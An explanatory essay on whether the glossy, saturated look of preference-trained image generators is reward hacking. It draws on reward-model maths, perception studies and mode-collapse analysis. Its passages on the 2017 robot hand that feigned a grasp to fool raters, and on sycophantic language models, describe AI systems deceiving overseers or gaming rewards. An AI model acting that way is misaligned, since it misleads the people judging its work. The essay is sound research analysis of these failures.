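# When images that people genuinely prefer count as exploits of human perception

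## What would make a preferred image an exploit?

Text-to-image generators turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train them on very large collections of captioned images. Many developers then train them further using people's judgments about which of two pictures is better. While this second round of training was becoming common, generated pictures drifted towards a style that many viewers now recognise at once, with smooth skin, even bright light, blurred backgrounds and polished surfaces. This glossy look, or "AI look", often comes with oversaturation, which means colours stronger than those in the scene or in the viewer's idea of it.

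Raters are the people whose judgments are used to train the image generator. A rater who picks a glossy picture over a plainer one usually does not feel deceived, so people disagree about what has happened. On one view, the glossy look is a perceptual exploit, a feature that wins approval through a quirk of perception rather than through what the judgment was meant to track. On the other view, raters like glossy pictures, the generator now makes them, and the training has worked.

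### From a rater's choice to a trained generator

Developers mostly ask raters to compare images, because then raters don't have to invent a scale. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which a person types a prompt, sees two images and clicks on the better one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one and asks again. In pilot runs they also tried showing four images at a time, and pairs without a tie button, but pairs with a tie button kept people more engaged and produced more agreement. The training set held 583,747 judgments from 4,375 people, who had come to the app because they wanted pictures.

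Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, recruited raters through a crowdsourcing firm instead. To qualify, each rater had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each pair of images. Their instructions named aesthetics, fit to the prompt and overall coherence, but Ma and colleagues set no fixed standard for any of these because they considered preference subjective. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training on a larger dataset of about 5 million votes, which visitors to a public leaderboard cast on images from more than 100 generators.

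A rater's stated preference is the image they pick in such a comparison, before any help or reflection. A generator in training produces far more images than people could compare, so developers use the stated preferences to train a reward model that stands in for the raters. It takes a prompt and an image and returns one number, which estimates how much raters would like that image for that prompt.

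To get from choices to numbers, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If d is the score of image A minus the score of image B, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2. Then d is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction because the formula uses only the difference between them.

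The scores are unknown at the start, and fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the image the rater chose. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) sets out this objective. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over hundreds of thousands or millions of pairs.

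*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that the formula assumes a preference depends only on the separate qualities of the two images, not on how they interact side by side. The formula also leaves out the rater's reasons. One rater may choose a portrait because it fits the prompt and another because the skin glows, but both votes raise the score in the same way.

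The usual precautions against careless rating don't help much here either. Ma and colleagues filtered the pairs that their recruited raters judged, training only on those where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95 percent. They also used pairs from the image generator Midjourney, with users' own selections as labels. Their model treats each score as a spread of possible values, to soften the effect of mistaken labels. Both measures deal with raters who contradict each other. If a quirk of perception moved nearly everyone the same way, the raters would agree, and the filter would keep the affected pairs.

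Once the reward model is ready, it replaces the raters. In one common method, the generator makes a batch of images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes images like the high scorers more likely and images like the low scorers less likely. Another method calculates how a small change in each of the generator's parameters would alter the score, then shifts the parameters in the direction that raises it. Neither method requires a person to look at the images during training.

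The choice of stand-in therefore matters. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports a test in which the same generator was trained twice, with only the reward model changed. Twelve raters compared the results on 100 prompts and chose images from the version trained with the newer reward model 77.5 percent of the time. The newer model's own developers ran the comparison, but the size of the margin suggests that two reward models, each fitted to human choices, can lead a generator to produce visibly different images.

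### Two gaps

Used loosely, "what people prefer" can mean any of three things: the reward model's score, the rater's choice, or whatever that choice was meant to reveal, such as which picture serves the person who wrote the prompt. The score can differ from the rater's choice, which can itself differ from what it was meant to reveal.

Developers can measure how well a reward model matches human raters by testing it on choices withheld from its training. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained, reached 70.5 percent accuracy under a scoring rule that gave half credit in some cases involving ties. Random guessing scored 56.8 percent under the same rule. Ma and colleagues report 76.9 percent for their own model on their own test set, where PickScore scored 65.6. Some of the shortfall may come from disagreement among people, which no model could eliminate, but some is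 plain error, and a generator can end up producing images that the model overrates. When Ma and colleagues used several reward models to select the best images over repeated rounds of generation, the images that PickScore selected had excessive colour. They support this with examples rather than a count. If raters would have rejected those images, the fault lies with the model, and identifying it requires no theory of preference.

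The gap between what a rater chooses and what was wanted is harder to pin down, because someone first has to say what was wanted. *Pick-a-Pic* provides a fairly uncontroversial example. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to guess which image each user had chosen, and these human judges scored only 68.0, below PickScore. Kirstain et al. point out that the user has an idea for a picture, perhaps an incomplete one, and may leave parts of it out of the prompt. An outside rater who sees the prompt but doesn't know the idea can choose sincerely and still miss what the user wanted.

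Vivid colour is a more contentious instance. Kirstain and colleagues also had people rank images from nine set-ups (three generators, each at three strengths of "guidance", a setting that ties the image more tightly to the prompt). They compared the rankings with a standard measure of how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real photographs. The correlation was −0.900, so the set-ups people liked best tended to score as least like photographs. They suspect that stronger guidance makes pictures more vivid, and that people typically prefer vivid pictures even though ordinary photographs look different. Whether this is a gap depends on the purpose, since the choices failed badly if they were meant to reveal which images look most like photographs, but not if they were meant to reveal which ones people enjoy.

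Developers seldom state their purpose precisely enough to settle whether a preferred image is an exploit. They name qualities like "aesthetics" and "overall visual quality", and a glossy portrait may have plenty of both. Sometimes a technical choice settles part of the question. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models* reports randomly altering the brightness, contrast and saturation of images while fitting a reward model, so that its scores would depend less on such low-level features. This is a sensible engineering step, but if voters really did like the stronger colour, it discouraged the model from learning that preference.

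The dispute over the glossy look is about the gap between what raters prefer and what was wanted. A better reward model would predict raters' preferences more accurately, and hardly anyone would object to that. But if raters like the gloss, even a model that predicts their preferences perfectly will score glossy images highly.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

Researchers have a name for what happens when training exploits a gap of this kind. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving, or at the cost of, what the reward was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They consider policies, a policy being any rule for acting. For present purposes a policy is a generator with a particular setting of its parameters. Write J1(π) for the average reward that policy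 π earns under one reward function and J2(π) for the average under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

Suppose the first reward function is the proxy, which training raises, and the second is the true reward, which the designers care about. Changing the policy from π to π′ then raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

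Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. A clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth one point to the owner, but the robot's proxy reward counts only the attic. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. If it cleans only the attic instead, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that almost every pair of reward functions is hackable in this sense. If policies can assign any probabilities to their actions, the only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward never varies. Reward models learned from human choices are therefore almost certainly hackable. But they concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable pair may not lead to any hacking in practice. Showing that the reward model behind glossy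 portraits is hackable would therefore prove little about the portraits.

The definition's symmetry matters more for the present question. If a pair of rewards is hackable, it remains hackable when the labels "proxy" and "true" are swapped. The definition takes the true reward as given and provides no way to find out what it is. So does the rival definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which counts a policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than some baseline policy. For image generators, a natural baseline would be the generator before preference training. This test is more forgiving, but someone must still specify the measure by which the later pictures are worse than the earlier ones.

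*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as occurring when scores increase but humans judge the images to be of lower quality or to show undesirable visual patterns. People can apply this definition by looking at the images. The paper also gives a formal version, based on the set of images that are perceptually acceptable for a given prompt. An image counts as hacked if at least one reward model scores it above every image in that set while its human-perceived quality is below that of every image in the set. The definition fits the failure that image researchers encounter most often, in which images collapse late in training while the score keeps rising, as *Pref-GRPO* (2025) documents.

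The two definitions classify the glossy portrait differently. Under the definition from Ba and colleagues, a hack has to look bad to humans, so an image they prefer cannot be one. This assumes an answer to the question in dispute. The definition was meant to catch collapsed images and shouldn't be read as a philosophical position, but when a test based on it finds no hacks, that is not evidence about whether the glossy look is an exploit.

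Under the definition from Skalse and colleagues, whether a change to an image generator counts as a hack depends on the true reward. If the true reward is the rater's choice, a change that makes the generator's images more popular with raters cannot lower it, so the change is not a hack. If the true reward is resemblance to a photograph, or to what the prompt's writer had in mind, the same change might well be one. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also defines hacking by a loss on the "true underlying objective", and it treats several common rewards that track human preference as partial measures of that objective.

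### The robot hand and the glossy portrait

In at least one well-known case, a rater's approval was plainly not the true reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes early work with DeepMind on training simulated robots from human comparisons. A person watched two short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to these choices, trained the robot to increase that reward, and produced new clips for comparison. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

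Another robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that from the rater's viewpoint it seemed to be holding something it had not touched. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

Later accounts differ slightly on what went wrong. OpenAI wrote that the robot's behaviour tricked the evaluators, while Skalse and colleagues, citing the same case, write that it tricked the reward model. OpenAI's remedy supports its own version. The lines were added to help people see, which would have been unnecessary if the raters had judged the clips correctly and only the reward model had been wrong. The raters' judgments did not match what was wanted because the behaviour exploited a quirk of perception: people are poor at judging depth from a single flat view.

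Nobody disputes that this was a hack, because the rater wanted a grasp and was wrong about whether the hand was holding the object, which was a fact about the simulation. A rater who learned that fact would withdraw approval at once, without further argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives a example with the same structure, in which a question-answering system gives a confident answer that stands up to human scrutiny, although the system knows, in a broad sense of the word, that the answer is incorrect.

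A rater who chose a glossy portrait may like it just as much after learning what influenced her choice. She could be told that the face has no pores because thousands of earlier choices rewarded faces without them, that no camera would have recorded that light, and that people tend to pick the more vivid of two pictures when they see them together. Nothing in the portrait corresponds to the robot's failure to grasp the object, and if she was asked which image she liked better, she answered correctly.

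Not every glossy portrait is such a clear case. If the prompt asked for a documentary photograph, and she chose the smooth face because she thought it was a more faithful record of a real one, then she was mistaken and might change her mind if told. Her case would then be close to that of the rater in front of the robot hand. The case is harder if she still likes the portrait when she has no mistaken belief left to correct, and three tests differ on what the true reward is then. Under reflective endorsement, her preference counts if she would stand by it after considering it and its causes. Under the informed-rater standard, it counts if raters with the relevant facts or training would share it. Under the test of designer intent, the portrait is a hack if it isn't the kind of picture the system's makers wanted.

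## Do people really prefer glossy, saturated and hyperreal images?

Experiments on colour, faces and bodies suggest that it is not rare for people to like a glossy portrait even when they have no mistaken beliefs about it. The evidence is better for some parts of the glossy look than for others. Colour is the easiest part to study because an experimenter can change it without changing anything else in the picture.

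### Colour

de Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya (1995), in *Naturalness and image quality*, worked with digitised pictures of natural scenes. They converted each pixel to CIELUV, a system of colour coordinates in which equal distances correspond roughly to equal visible differences. One coordinate gives lightness. The other two, u* and v*, place the colour on a plane with grey at the centre. Chroma, the strength of a colour, is its distance from grey:

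C* = √(u*² + v*²).

The hue angle, which is the direction from grey, separates reds from greens and blues. To make a picture more colourful, the researchers multiplied the chroma of every pixel by the same constant. For example, a pixel with u* = 30 and v* = 40 has a chroma of 50. Multiplying by 1.2 moves it to 36 and 48, which raises the chroma to 60 and leaves the hue and lightness unchanged. In other versions, they changed the hue angle and kept the chroma fixed.

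Ten people then rated the pictures for quality and naturalness. Both ratings fell as soon as the hues moved away from the originals, while changes in chroma mattered less. The two ratings mostly rose and fell together, but chroma produced a small but systematic exception. People preferred more colourful pictures even though they rated them as somewhat unnatural.

*Naturalness and Image Quality* (de Ridder, 1996), a follow-up that also varied lightness, found that perceived colourfulness rose steadily with average saturation, while quality and naturalness each rose to a peak and then fell. The difference between quality and naturalness was clearest at the original lightness and smallest in the darkest pictures. *Perceptual quality of color images of natural scenes* (Fedorovskaya, Blommaert and de Ridder, 1997) also concluded that people generally prefer a more colourful image to the original.

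These results partly support Kirstain and colleagues' suspicion that people prefer vivid pictures. People preferred pictures a little more colourful than the natural ones, but liked them less as colour increased further.

That limit may depend on what people are asked. In *Subjective evaluation of natural high‐saturated images on a wide gamut display*, Kumakura, Schmid and colleagues (2019) used a screen that can show stronger colours than an ordinary one. They first measured the level of chroma each viewer liked best, then collected ratings of weaker and stronger versions for valence (how pleasant the image felt) and arousal (how stirring it was). Whether viewers preferred the original or a more saturated version depended on how strong the original colours were. But the ratings did not drop when chroma exceeded the viewers' favourite level. This needn't contradict de Ridder's curves, since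 a picture can feel pleasant and still look poor in quality. However, a developer who asked only how pleasant an image felt might get little warning that the colours had become too strong.

Viewers in these experiments also had no real scene to compare with the picture when they judged how natural it looked. They presumably relied on their idea of how such scenes look, and people's ideas of colour can be wrong. *A study of preferred and natural memory colours across different ethnic groups* (Cao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on memory colours, the colours that people associate with familiar objects. In an experiment by the colour scientist C. J. Bartleson, 50 observers, about half of whom worked in colour-related industries, heard the name of an object and chose the best match for it from 931 colour samples. Their memories were quite accurate for hue and brightness, but they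 remembered every object as more saturated than it was, and preferred it that way. But in another study in the review, remembered saturation rose only for objects whose colours were already strong. In a third, which used real food and skin, the preferred colour differed significantly from the actual one only for butter, which people wanted lighter.

So a viewer can choose oversaturated grass for two different reasons. She may think grass really is that green, and measuring the grass would prove her wrong. Or she may notice that the green is too strong and like it anyway. The second reason applies to the participants who gave their highest quality ratings to pictures they considered somewhat unnatural. They weren't mistaken about naturalness, at least by their own standard of what was natural.

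### Faces that look more real

The same distinction applies to hyperreal images, which are synthetic images that people judge more real, or more ideal, than photographs of real things. People who say a generated face looks more real may falsely believe that it belongs to an actual person, but finding it more attractive is a preference that need not rest on any mistake. Reports on generated faces often fail to distinguish the two judgments.

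*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) provides good evidence that people hold this mistaken belief. The researchers showed 124 White adults in the United States 100 faces each, half of them photographs and half generated by Nvidia's StyleGAN2. Participants judged 65.9 percent of the generated faces to be human, against 51.1 percent of the photographs. Guessing would have given about 50 percent for both, so people were picking up some difference between the two kinds of face and interpreting it the wrong way round. Those who made the most errors on generated faces also tended to be the most confident.

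All the faces in that experiment were White. When Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier 315-participant experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, they found a similar gap for White faces (69.5 percent against 52.2) and none for other faces (50.5 against 51.3). They suggest that the generator had learned White faces especially well because these made up about 69 percent of its training images.

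Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) extended the work to older people in *When fakes feel real*. They enrolled 156 adults, who rated faces in a brain scanner on an 11-point scale from certainly fake to certainly real, and analysed ratings from 147 of them. Both age groups rated StyleGAN2 faces as more real than photographs, by 0.25 points among people aged 18 to 37 and by 1.11 points among those aged 60 to 89. In the 126 participants with usable scans, generated faces produced less activity in the anterior insula, a region that earlier studies link to detecting untrustworthy cues. Activity there was also lower when people rated a face as more real. The scans show a correlate of believing that a face is real, but they don't identify which features of the faces led to that belief.

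Washburn and colleagues did not ask whether anyone found the generated faces attractive, although an article about their study in the science magazine Nautilus describes the faces as prototypical, attractive and familiar. The researchers say future research should examine how attractiveness, among other qualities, influences judgments of realness.

The mistaken belief also seems to depend on the generator or the choice of faces. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) describes a test with faces from diffusion models, a newer type of generator than StyleGAN2. The faces were Black, East Asian, South Asian and White. This time people judged the photographs real more often than the generated faces. The test can't separate the effects of the generator and the mix of faces, since both had changed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that images from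 current text-to-image systems look more real than photographs.

To find out what had misled people, Miller and colleagues recruited another 610 participants, told them nothing about generated images, and had each rate faces on one of 14 qualities. On average, the generated faces were more attractive, more familiar, closer to average and less memorable than the photographed ones. With the other qualities held constant, people judged attractive faces and faces with smooth skin human less often, which suggests that attractiveness was not why they took generated faces for real. An increase of one standard deviation in smoothness went with a drop of 0.61 standard deviations in "human" judgments. For attractiveness the drop was 0.27. Good proportions did the most to make faces convincing, followed by eyes that seemed alive and a sense of familiarity.

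People who are looking for fakes tend to treat smooth skin as evidence that a face isn't real, though some raters may still choose a smooth face because they think it is a more faithful record of a real one. Many raters also know that the images are generated. Users of Kirstain and colleagues' app, for example, knew that no camera was involved, so they didn't choose one picture over another because they believed it was a photograph.

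### Faces and bodies that people like more

The preference is clearest when the same people judge both realism and appeal. *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women* (Zakreski, Marečková and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 649 Czech-speaking adults attracted to women, 604 of them men. Each person rated 30 images of nude women: five each of photographs, AI-generated images, older-style computer graphics, women with apparent surgical enhancement, silicone dolls and Japanese-style erotic drawings. Participants rated realism, aesthetic appeal and sexual attractiveness on sliders from 0 to 100, and pleasantness on a five-point scale.

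The AI-generated images ranked first and the photographs second on every measure except realism, where the order was reversed. On the pleasantness scale, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean was 3.90 to 4.09 for the AI-generated images and 3.43 to 3.64 for the photographs.

It is therefore hard to argue that people liked the generated bodies because they looked more real than real ones. But averages can't show what each participant believed, and some people who gave the generated images high scores may have taken them for photographs. Compared with younger participants, older participants found the generated women more realistic and more attractive. They also found the photographed women more attractive, but no more realistic, so liking an image more does not seem to require believing more strongly that it is real.

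The comparison has weaknesses, several of which favoured the generated images. The researchers produced three candidates for each generated figure and kept the best, and some of their prompts asked for an attractive face. They chose the photographs from a casting database because they resembled the computer-graphics figures. The sample probably over-represents people with unusual sexual interests, because some participants came from an outreach programme for them. The study used only five images of each kind, so its sample of 649 people gives a precise estimate of how much they liked those images, but not necessarily of how much people like generated images in general.

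A much smaller test found a preference for generated faces even though nobody had asked the generators for beautiful ones. According to Nautilus, the plastic surgeon and AI researcher Nitzan Kenig led an experiment in which three plastic surgeons rated the attractiveness of 50 generated female faces and photographs of 50 human models. The generated faces averaged 7.8 out of 10 and the models 6.9. The organisers did not tell the surgeons that the set contained generated images, but the surgeons said they suspected it, and they still rated the generated faces higher on average. Three raters from a single profession are too few to represent viewers in general, so the 0.9-point difference is weak evidence.

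One of the 50 generated faces came from a prompt for a young, ugly female face, but the magazine describes the result as worthy of a model, with flawless skin and full lips. Anyone judging it for attractiveness could sincerely rate it highly, even though the person who wrote the prompt would have good reason to reject it.

Some studies in dentistry have found larger gaps. *Perception of AI-generated smile versus real orthodontic treatment outcomes* (2026) reports mean attractiveness scores of 78.8 for generated smiles and 37.9 for the real results of treatment. Dentists gave the generated smiles 76.6 and the real ones 42.6, while laypeople gave them 81.1 and 37.8. Generated smiles may score higher partly because an orthodontist has to work with the patient's teeth and a generator doesn't. The dentists may be right about which smiles look better, but their scores would be a poor guide to what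 treatment can achieve. Tirkkonen, Gasparello and colleagues, in *Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance*, also found that people rated generated faces as more attractive than real faces after orthodontic treatment. Their participants had limited ability to tell the two apart, so mistaken beliefs about which faces were real may have contributed.

Generated images do not outperform real ones on every subject. *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content* reports that people were less willing to eat the food shown in generated pictures than the food shown in real ones.

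The evidence on gloss itself is less direct. Miller and colleagues used blurred or mostly plain backgrounds for both generated and photographed faces. Washburn and colleagues, and Zakreski and colleagues, placed every figure against grey. Blurred backgrounds therefore can't explain their results, but these studies also didn't test whether people like blurred backgrounds. Smooth skin varied together with face shape, expression and much else. Zakreski and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the generated images for their sharpness, but they did not vary sharpness separately. People preferred certain generated faces and bodies as wholes, and we can only infer how much skin, light or polish contributed.

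### Why exaggerated or idealised images might please

A well-known explanation comes from the study of animals. In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that animals sometimes respond more strongly to an exaggerated model than to the real thing. Herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also described oystercatchers, a kind of shore bird, trying to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. The usual explanation is that the animal responds to a few simple features, such as redness or size. It rarely meets a bill or an egg far outside the normal range in the wild, so natural selection has done little to limit its response to exaggerated ones.

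Strong colour seems a reasonable candidate for an exploit of human perception, since people often prefer a version of a scene that is more colourful than the original. If it is one, the effect is mild, because de Ridder's participants liked images less when colour was increased past a certain point.

Bodies fit the account less well. Zakreski and colleagues chose their surgical category for its exaggerated lips, breasts and hips, and a simple version of the theory predicts that viewers would like these images best. Instead, the images came last for aesthetic appeal, pleasantness and attractiveness, though on attractiveness they were not reliably behind the erotic drawings. The researchers conclude that a taste for surgically enhanced bodies may be acquired rather than inborn. The test is imperfect because the women in that category all wore high heels, and viewers may have disliked signs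 of surgery more than the proportions themselves. But the generated figures, which viewers liked best, were modelled on computer-graphics figures that the researchers had designed to look fairly natural, so exaggerated anatomy is unlikely to explain their success.

For faces, the leading explanation is averageness, which is almost the opposite of exaggeration. Face-space theory, as Miller and colleagues describe it, treats every face as a point in a space whose many dimensions are the ways faces differ. The average face is at the centre and distinctive faces are further out. Very few people are close to average on every dimension, even though many are on any single one. If there were ten independent dimensions and two-thirds of people were near the average on each, the share near it on all ten would be (2/3)^10, or about 1.7 percent. A generator that favours the most common features could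 produce such faces routinely. Kenig makes a related point, that the unattainable thing about generated faces is how often all the desirable features occur together.

People in many places seem to prefer average faces to distinctive ones. *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* cites a study of 1,550 faces from ten populations, in which distinctive faces were less attractive in every population. Symmetry had no significant association with attractiveness, although people often mention it as a source of beauty.

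Generated images may also look idealised because of their training data. The sociologist AJ Alvero points out in Nautilus that image generators learn largely from pictures on the internet, where people upload their better photographs and attractive people appear more often than they do in the street. A generator that copied these pictures accurately would still produce unusually attractive faces. StyleGAN2 learned from photographs alone, with no raters choosing between its outputs, and Miller and colleagues' participants still found its faces more attractive than real ones. So at least some idealisation can appear without preference training.

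Averageness better explains why people like generated faces than why they mistake them for real ones. Miller and colleagues found that a face's distinctiveness did not itself predict how often people judged it human, although related qualities such as familiarity and good proportions did. *Human detection of AI-generated faces* also cites evidence that closeness to the average does not reliably predict how real a synthetic face appears.

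### What a cause leaves open

If one of these explanations is right, a rater might like a portrait because her visual system favours faces near the average. A developer who knew this would understand why she chose it, but would still have to decide whether her choice should count in the portrait's favour.

The gull chick is clearly making a mistake, because it pecks at a bill to get food and the red rod has none. To say that the rater is making a similar mistake about the portrait, we would have to know what her liking was supposed to bring her. If she wanted a picture to enjoy, she has one. A taste for average faces may once have helped people choose healthy partners, and a generated face is no use for that. But someone choosing an illustration isn't looking for a partner, and it's hard to see why she should limit herself to pleasures that served her ancestors' purposes.

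The explanations also cover preferences that hardly anyone objects to. People who enjoy strong colour in a generated landscape may enjoy it for the same reasons in a painting or a flower bed. If a perceptual cause were enough to discredit a preference, it would discredit nearly all judgments about pictures. It would be just as hasty to conclude that a preference is legitimate because it is widespread or has deep biological roots. Even if people across ten populations share a taste, some of them may not want an image generator to cater to it.

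Whether a preference is legitimate also doesn't settle whether satisfying it is harmless. In a preprint by Alvero and colleagues, described in Nautilus and not yet peer-reviewed, 570 people played recruiters and looked at job applicants' profiles. After seeing a profile with a generated face, they rated applicants with real photographs 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness. If the result holds up, it is a reason to worry about the spread of hyperreal faces. But the harm would fall on the applicants, and it would be the same whether the recruiters' liking for the generated faces was a perceptual exploit or a sound preference.

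## How does training turn a mild preference into a uniform look?

Training can turn a small majority preference among raters into nearly uniform output, even when the reward model predicts the raters perfectly. That may be why so many generated pictures look alike when raters have only a mild taste for stronger colour.

### From 55 percent to 98 percent

Developers usually don't let a generator chase its score without limit. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the generator as it was before preference training. Write π0(x) for the probability that the base model produces image x for a given prompt, π(x) for the probability after training, and r(x) for the reward model's score. Training then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

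average of r(x) − β · KL(π, π0).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(x)/π0(x)) over the images the trained generator produces. It is zero if the trained generator and the base model behave identically, and grows as they diverge. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution. A small increase in the probability of image x changes the quantity above at a rate of r(x) − β(ln(π(x)/π0(x)) + 1). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every image, because otherwise the generator could gain by moving probability from one image to another. Solving for π(x) gives

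π(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The right-hand side still needs rescaling to make the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and a smaller β makes this factor grow faster.

Suppose a prompt can produce only glossy or plain images, and raters choose glossy over plain 55 percent of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the glossy score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the base model makes each kind half the time, the odds of a glossy image after training are exp(0.20/β) to 1, where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the base model. At β = 1 the odds are 1.22 to 1, which means 55 percent glossy images, the same as the raters' choices. At β = 0.1 they are 7.4 to 1, or 88 percent. At β = 0.05 they are 55 to 1, or 98 percent. With no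 penalty, the average score is highest when the model makes only glossy images.

This example shows how the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how strong the mechanism is in any actual system. Real generators can make far more than two kinds of image, and training rarely reaches the exact optimum. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, so a developer who sets β to 0.1 won't necessarily get 88 percent.

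Raters would gain little from the extra gloss. If they compared one random image from the 98 percent generator with one from the base model, both images would be of the same kind half the time, and we can assume those votes would split evenly. In nearly all the other cases, the trained generator's image would be glossy and the base model's plain, and the glossy one would win 55 percent of the votes. Overall, the trained generator would win about 52 percent of comparisons, although plain images have almost disappeared from its output.

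### Why a perfect reward model doesn't prevent this

Xiao, Li and colleagues make a similar argument about language models in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). If 51 percent of raters prefer one answer and 49 percent another, training without a penalty produces only the majority's answer. The usual penalty causes a different distortion by carrying over the base model's biases. In the example above, a base model that made 80 percent glossy images would make 83 percent after training at β = 1, even though raters prefer gloss only 55 percent of the time. Both distortions remain even if the reward model represents people's preferences exactly.

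They propose replacing the penalty with −ln π(x), a term that rewards variety. The optimum then becomes π(x) ∝ exp(r(x)), which in the two-image example gives 55 percent glossy and 45 percent plain regardless of the base model. They tested a version of this on two language models and measured how far each ended up from the preferences in its reward model. The distance was 1.57 for one model and 0.68 for the other, compared with 2.23 and 1.16 under standard training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward. On that account, the usual penalty only counteracts the collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully.

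It isn't obvious that a generator's output should match the raters' split. If 55 percent of people always want gloss and 45 percent never do, a generator that makes 98 percent glossy images fails nearly half its users. But if everyone is close to indifferent and picks gloss 55 percent of the time, each user loses very little. Pooled votes can't distinguish these cases, because gloss gets 55 percent of the vote in both.

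Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the most exact account of what raters contribute. They study flattery in language models, meaning answers that agree with a user's false belief, but their main theorem covers any measurable feature of the output. For gloss, let p be the share of glossy images from the base model. Let m1 be the average of exp(r(x)/β) among its glossy images, m0 the average among its plain ones, and Z the average over all of them. Training changes the share of glossy images by

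p(1 − p)(m1 − m0)/Z.

In the example with β = 0.1, setting the plain score to 0 gives m1 = 7.44, m0 = 1 and Z = 4.22. The change is 0.25 × 6.44/4.22, or 0.38, which raises the share from 50 to 88 percent. If the reward model scored both kinds alike, the share would not change. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create it, so the bias must come from the learned reward.

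When the reward is learned from raters' comparisons, a feature can win most of them and still have the lower average score, because that score depends on the average of the log-odds. Suppose raters favour the glossy image by 55 to 45 in nine pairs, but reject it by 90 to 10 in a tenth, where the skin looks like wax. The nine pairs add 0.20 each and the tenth subtracts 2.20, so glossy images score slightly lower on average. With a heavy penalty, say β = 10, training would make gloss a little rarer. At β = 0.1 it would raise the share of glossy images from 50 to 87 percent, because the exponential factor gives high-scoring images much more weight and the waxy ones almost disappear.

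Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction in language models. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreeing answers more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

The theorem assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data and training that reaches the exact optimum. "Bias" also has a clear meaning in its setting, because the user's belief is false and a rater who rewards agreement has let something else outweigh the truth. A rater who prefers glossy images isn't overlooking a fact in this way, so the theorem supports the claim that training can magnify the preference, but not the claim that the preference is a bias.

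Image generators do lose variety in practice. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, compared versions of the generator FLUX.1-dev trained on scores from HPS-v2.1, an earlier reward model in the same series as Ma and colleagues' model. They used 3,200 prompts specifying kinds of people, art styles, layouts and lighting. After training with one common method, the generator's score for coverage of art styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044, and its score for photographic variety from 0.408 to 0.168. Its faces were nearly identical even when the prompts described different people. When prompts asked for dark, low-key lighting or black and white, it produced its usual look instead.

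A colour picture isn't a better answer for someone who asked for black and white, even if most people prefer colour. But the reward model didn't make this outcome inevitable. A generator trained on the same scores with another method had wider coverage of art styles (0.234) than the original generator, although its photographic variety still fell somewhat, to 0.352.

### One bright picture or a world of them

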